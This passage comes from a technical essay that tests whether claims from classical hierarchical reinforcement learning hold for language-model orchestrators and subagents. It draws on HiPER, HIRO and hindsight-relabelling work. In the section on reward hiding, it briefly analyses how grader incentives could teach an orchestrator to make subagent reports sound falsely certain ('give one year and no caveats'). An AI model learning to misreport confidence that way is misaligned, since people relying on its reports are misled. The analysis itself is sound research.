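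The boundaries between subgoals also have to fall in useful places. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues trained HiPER on a 0.6B model with the KEEP penalty set to zero. By the end, the agent was discarding a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns. In another version, they subtracted 0.1 from the advantage of switching after one turn and from the advantage of keeping a subgoal that had already lasted eight turns. Early switches fell to 7% of turns, and success on ALFWorld rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. With three runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is 0.2 to 16.0 points. They did not test whether a tuned KEEP penalty would have done as well.

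In all these experiments, one agent plans and acts in one context, so none tests delegation. An orchestrated episode has clearer boundaries because a program records when each subagent starts and reports back. If the subagents are frozen, the developer can apply the subgoal formula to the orchestrator's delegations without having to assign credit to the subagents' actions.

Trained subagents are a harder case, whether or not they share weights with the orchestrator. At a boundary in ALFWorld, the environment describes the state, so V_high rises because the agent is actually holding the cup. After a delegation, the state includes the subagent's own report. If a report that confidently gives the wrong year raises V_high from 0.5 to 0.8, the subagent's tokens receive +0.3 credit, and the later failure of the whole task doesn't change that. Segment credit would reward such reports until the value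 estimate learned to discount them.

The claim therefore carries over to the orchestrator's own decisions. It also suggests a method worth trying for trained subagents, but HiPER's scores don't show that the method would work for them.

### Hierarchy helps mainly through exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated what hierarchy adds, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a target, either in a maze or without one. HIRO and two other hierarchical methods did well. Ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress, even though some single-level policy is always as good as the best hierarchical one when the robot observes the full state, as it did here.

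A manager's choices last longer than single actions and are more meaningful. For example, a position to walk to is a more natural unit than a force on a joint. Either property could make learning from experience easier or lead the agent to gather better experience, which gives four possible explanations for why hierarchy helps.

HIRO's manager normally sets a goal every ten steps. In the first experiment, Nachum and colleagues varied that interval separately for learning and for gathering experience. Any interval longer than one step was enough for learning. Longer intervals for gathering experience tended to help on three of the four tasks, but even one step allowed some progress.

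The second experiment trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow agent drew 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. It roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor, as long as its updates added up rewards over several steps. An ordinary agent with the same kind of update but only its own experience had made almost no progress, so the data made most of the difference.

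Nachum and colleagues then removed the manager. In one version, a program switched at random between an agent trained on the task reward and an agent trained to walk to random positions. In another, five agents trained on the task reward took turns. Each version matched the hierarchical methods on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that, for the tasks and designs they tested, most of the benefit came from exploration. They did not test transfer to new tasks.

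Two conditions behind this finding are different for an orchestrator. First, an untrained robot that applies random forces to its joints rarely gets anywhere, so it collects much better data when a manager sends it to distant positions. A pretrained language model already acts in meaningful units, such as search queries. Second, the robot observes everything it needs at each step, so it doesn't have to remember anything, whereas an agent that has read forty web pages may have run out of context.

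The benefits of a fresh context and parallel work therefore differ in kind from the benefit in the robot experiments. Even with perfect training data, a single agent would still have to fit forty pages into one context and read them one after another. Kimi K2.5's results fit this explanation, since most of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp disappeared once the single agent could discard old history.

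The evidence from *HIPIF* is less clean than it first appears. Its single agent replaces the history of each finished subgoal with a short record of the subgoal and its result. With a 3B model, it solved 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.9% when Diao and colleagues removed both the subgoals and this folding of history. They attribute the gain largely to less interference from long contexts. But the full system used about 16,600 input tokens over 16.5 steps, and the reduced one used about 37,800 over 38 steps. Both averaged roughly 1,000 tokens per step, so the full system's average context was no shorter, and it used fewer tokens because it finished sooner. The reduced system's ALFWorld scores also match those printed for two other methods in every category, which suggests a copying error.

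Exploration still helps an orchestrator avoid serial collapse. If the subagents are frozen, better exploration could improve only how the orchestrator learns to delegate. If the subagents are also learning, varied delegations might give them more varied practice too, whether or not they share the orchestrator's weights. Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO did worse when both levels shared one network with separate outputs, but that network started from random weights, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained models.

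The 2019 finding doesn't explain why orchestration helps, but a developer could find out by reusing the shadow experiment. The developer would train a single agent on transcripts of orchestrated episodes, then compare it with the swarm on an equal token budget. If the agent performed as well as the swarm, better training data would explain the swarm's advantage. If it did so only when it could discard old history, the limit on context would be the more likely cause.

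### Hiding the task reward keeps a worker's aims local

Reward hiding gives a worker no incentive to influence its manager or pursue the whole task. This holds only if the worker's reward measures the subgoal exactly, no other reward updates the worker's parameters, and the worker has no habits from earlier training. It never applied to classical designs that reward the task's outcome, such as the options in the 2019 robot experiments.

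The claim fails at the first step under a broadcast reward, whether or not the orchestrator and subagents share weights. Part of it holds when a judge scores each subtask, because a separate subagent model trained only on the judge's score still has local incentives, although they may not match the subtask. Sharing weights, as in Recursive Agent Optimization, weakens these local incentives because the orchestrator's reward also updates the subagents.

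Frozen subagents may look like the safest case because the training run gives them no new incentives, not because of reward hiding. They still keep whatever behaviors they learned in earlier training.

The task reward can also influence a frozen subagent's reports indirectly. If the grader scores confident answers higher, the orchestrator may learn to write "give one year and no caveats", which will make the reports sound more certain even though the subagent's weights haven't changed. A feudal manager could choose where to send its worker but couldn't control how the worker described the result. A developer who tries several checkpoints as subagents and keeps the one with the best final score also selects for whatever the grader scores highly. These effects follow from the incentives, but the experiments on frozen subagents discussed earlier did not measure them.

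Work on feudal learning therefore provides little evidence about subagents in general. To the extent that the judge is accurate, it supports a limited claim about separate models that earn only a local reward.

### Relabelling past subgoals stabilizes training

HIRO relabels old episodes because its worker has changed since producing them. Relabeling is useful only if the developer stores old episodes and the worker is still learning. It also needs alternative goals that a program can score.

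Relabeling old subgoals is unnecessary when the subagents are frozen. Even when subagents are learning, basic GRPO trains on the model's latest attempts and then discards them, so few records become outdated. Outdated records become a problem again if a developer reuses old episodes to save computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes one system that reuses episodes this way. ArCHer trains its upper-level value estimate on stored episodes, but its two levels are whole turns and single tokens, so it has no delegated subgoal to relabel.

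Existing language versions of relabelling descend from Hindsight Experience Replay rather than HIRO. Hindsight Experience Replay replaces the goal of a failed attempt with the outcome the attempt reached. If a robot was supposed to move by (3, 4) but moved by (3, 0), the method records the attempt as a successful example of moving by (3, 0). This makes up for a shortage of successes, whereas HIRO relabels old data because the worker's behaviour changes during training.

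*AgentHER* (2026) replaces the numeric goal with a written request. GPT-4o-mini reads a summary of what a failed run achieved and writes a new user request that the run would satisfy perfectly. Then, in place of HIRO's arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks the request against the transcript and is instructed to accept it only if the transcript clearly supports every claim.

A subagent asked for a firm's founding year might return 2004, the year of a merger. Relabelling might change the request to "Find the year in which this firm merged with its competitor." The checking model can confirm that the transcript contains a page giving 2004 for the merger, which is easier than finding out when the firm began, but it can't verify that the page is right. Training on the relabelled example gives practice in finding merger dates, which may or may not help with founding dates.

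*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled runs to write advice for later attempts. A model rewrites the task to fit what the agent did, and about half of the failed runs then count as successes. An approach that was previously useful only as an example of what to avoid can then be recommended for another kind of task. Starting from equal numbers of successes and failures, converting half the failures should produce 75% successes, but the paper reports about 66%.

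*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses relabelling during reinforcement learning to train robot policies that act on images and a written instruction. When a policy can't yet do a task, the method relabels its failed attempts with tasks they did accomplish and trains on the relabelled attempts, in the hope that the progress will transfer back to the original task. According to the paper's review of earlier work, researchers had mostly used language relabelling to enlarge fixed datasets.

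None of these methods makes HIRO's correction, and the two approaches can assign different instructions to the same transcript. HIRO chooses the instruction most likely to make the current subagent produce the old transcript. If that subagent still confuses mergers with foundings, the chosen instruction may well be the original request for a founding year, whereas hindsight relabelling would change the request to one about the merger. HIRO's success is therefore not evidence that rewriting failed tasks stabilizes training, and a gain from rewritten tasks would not confirm that HIRO's method works for language models.

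A developer could test HIRO's correction on separately trained models by reusing old episodes with and without it. If the orchestrator and subagents shared weights, the result would be harder to interpret, because each update would also change the orchestrator. Until someone runs such a test, there is no direct evidence that the claim about stability holds for subagents.

### Two mistakes in judging a precedent

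When a premise of classical hierarchical reinforcement learning fails for language models, that counts only against the results that depend on it. For example, text subgoals have no distance between them, but HiPER's way of assigning credit doesn't use a distance. Neither does the prediction, from work on degenerate options, that an orchestrator trained only on outcomes may stop delegating.

The opposite mistake is to accept a precedent because the diagrams look alike. A diagram with a "planner" above an "executor" could represent HiPER, FeUdal Networks or Kimi K2.5. In HiPER, one model does both jobs in a single context. The FeUdal worker earns part of its reward for moving in the direction its manager chose, and K2.5's subagents don't learn. Citing HiPER's 97.4% as evidence for delegation is an example of this mistake, as is citing reward hiding in support of a system with a broadcast reward.

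| Classical claim | Premises it uses | Frozen subagents | Separately trained models | Shared weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit is easier to assign by segments | Segment boundaries, and value estimates that track real progress | Boundaries are exact, and only the orchestrator needs credit | Boundaries are exact, but reports can mislead the value estimate | Same risk from reports; sharing itself is no obstacle | Carries over for the orchestrator; untested for subagents |
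| Hierarchy helps mainly through exploration | A fully observed state, and skills that start from nothing | Both fail; exploration affects only how the orchestrator learns to delegate | Both fail, though subagents may get more varied practice | Both fail; the classical result against sharing began from random weights | Doesn't explain the gains of orchestration, but the shadow experiment is reusable |
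| Hiding the task reward keeps a worker's aims local | A purely local and exact reward, no other reward on the same weights, no earlier habits | No new incentives, but old habits remain | Fails under a broadcast reward; partly holds if a judge's score is the only reward | Fails under a broadcast reward; weaker with a judge, because the orchestrator's reward updates the subagents | Holds only in part, and only for local rewards |
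| Relabelling past subgoals stabilizes training | Stored episodes, a changing lower level, and goals that a program can generate and score | Nothing to correct | Relevant if the developer reuses old episodes; a model must write the candidate instructions | Same, and each update also changes the orchestrator | Unnecessary for frozen subagents and untested for trained ones; hindsight versions solve another problem |
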